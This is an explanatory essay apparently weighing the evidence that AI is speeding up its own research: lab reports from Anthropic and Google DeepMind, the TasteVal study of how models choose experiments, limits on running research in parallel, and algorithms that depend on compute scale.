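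Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a sensible reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

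Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Still, the two figures can both be right, because by Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed.

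Doubling the speed of research doesn't show that the gains compound. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast and then stops improving, progress stays at the new speed. Progress has also sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when companies began training models to reason at length. A speed-up that kept growing over several generations of models, with compute held fixed, would be stronger evidence of compounding.

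In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely in September, up from 7.5% in April. The rest needed a person's work. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

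Google's own index of 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 a month after, which is 1.3 times as fast and matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute, but a few months of data can't rule out a modest speed-up.

Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The report's findings may not hold for newer models, but an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Kavukcuoglu had new models to promote. Pichai had said in October that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself without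 people. Both remarks can be true, because AI can speed up research a good deal while people still direct it.

### Choosing experiments

To do research without people, AI has to decide which experiments to run as well as write the code for them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make these decisions on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the paper compared the models with the best expert on each.

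The researchers measured how much compute a model needed to reach the same score as the expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, a difference due mostly to the expert's salary.

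A doubling every three months would greatly speed up the research loop, since doubling a lab's efficiency gains it as much as running its experiments twice as fast. But the final scores, after the full 40 hours, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are improving only gradually.

The experiments were also mostly combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so the short tasks may not reward invention. The scoring method is often hidden in real research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The models also did not have to choose their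 own problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would keep accelerating on its own over most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, this would happen only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So the conclusion depends heavily on removing people from the process, which neither Anthropic nor Google has done.

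### How far research divides

The calculation with r assumes that a million AI researchers can do a thousand times as much useful work as a thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. A second factory can double the number of robots made, but a second team that finds the same algorithm as the first adds no new algorithm. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

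Some research also has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. They can't do it in ten minutes, however many engineers they bring in, because the engineers have to find an improvement, build it, test it and use what they learned to find the next. AI experiments have the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly point out that researchers with more time can base each experiment on earlier results, whereas extra chips only let them run more experiments at once.

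Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the usual models, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting it back together. The scarcer of the two, researchers or the means of using them together, sets the pace. Suppose a lab can run a million AI researchers but can find different useful work for only 10,000 at a time. Doubling the million would achieve nothing until the lab found a way to raise the 10,000. Trammell describes three possibilities:

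1. The number that can work usefully together grows at least as fast as the number of researchers. The limit never matters, and the simple models are right.
2. It grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

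Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and read each other's logs without training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

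Work can be divided well among many agents when the pieces are easy to check, as in computer-checked mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. That is about 625 pages of the human proof a day, or 12 to 13 pages per agent if there were 50.

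A long proof consists of many smaller results, each with an exact statement. Once the statement of a result is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it in a later step. A program checks each piece, so no agent has to rely on another's unchecked proof. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, which gave the agents a rough list of the pieces.

AI research rarely comes with such a plan. The result of one experiment often decides which to run next, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. In Brilliantov and colleagues' machine-learning competitions, teams of agents did no better than a single agent. Finding new algorithms probably falls between those competitions and the proofs, and parts of it, such as speeding up code without changing its output, are close to the proofs.

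### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the best past algorithms worked so well partly because compute kept growing. If compute stayed fixed during a software intelligence explosion, new algorithms might therefore help less than the historical record suggests.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare algorithmic progress with growing and fixed compute. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency roughly every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling every 13 months. An estimate of r = 1.5 based on the first rate would fall to about 0.76, below the threshold, if it were based on the second.

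Davidson agrees that the bias is real but thinks it is small in AI companies' estimates. It grows with how much compute increases between an algorithm's discovery and the measurement of its benefit. In his invented example, a tripling of compute raised the measured gain from 2.5 to 3.3. Correcting for a bias of that size would lower an r of 1.5 only to about 1.1, still above the threshold. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so the bias would be smaller still.

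His argument seems right if his guess about the companies is right, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. It applies less well to estimates based on long historical series, where compute grew by many orders of magnitude. It also leaves open whether researchers on fixed compute would run out of good algorithms to find. Forethought notes that larger runs may make new kinds of algorithm possible, in which case estimates based on past progress could be too high or too low. There might be many more algorithms to find in an explosion that started after training runs reached 10^32 FLOP than in one that started at 10^27.

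Even if a leading company's stock of chips stopped growing, it would still be large. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson argues that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably big enough to show which algorithms will work at scale. In practice compute would keep growing, though the supply of memory chips and electricity limits how fast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher economic output can pay for more compute and data, so the revenue loop could relieve a shortage holding back the research loop.

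### Faster research and faster use

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad abilities that most work needs. The research loop depends mainly on the narrow ones. AI could therefore get better very quickly at improving AI, while its ability to handle an insurance dispute or run a factory improved much more slowly.

Most of the evidence for acceleration concerns the narrow kind. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer can score in minutes. A faster loop would help most in new fields with a similar test, because a better learning algorithm could produce a working system sooner. A hospital would still need to test such a system on patients before relying on it.
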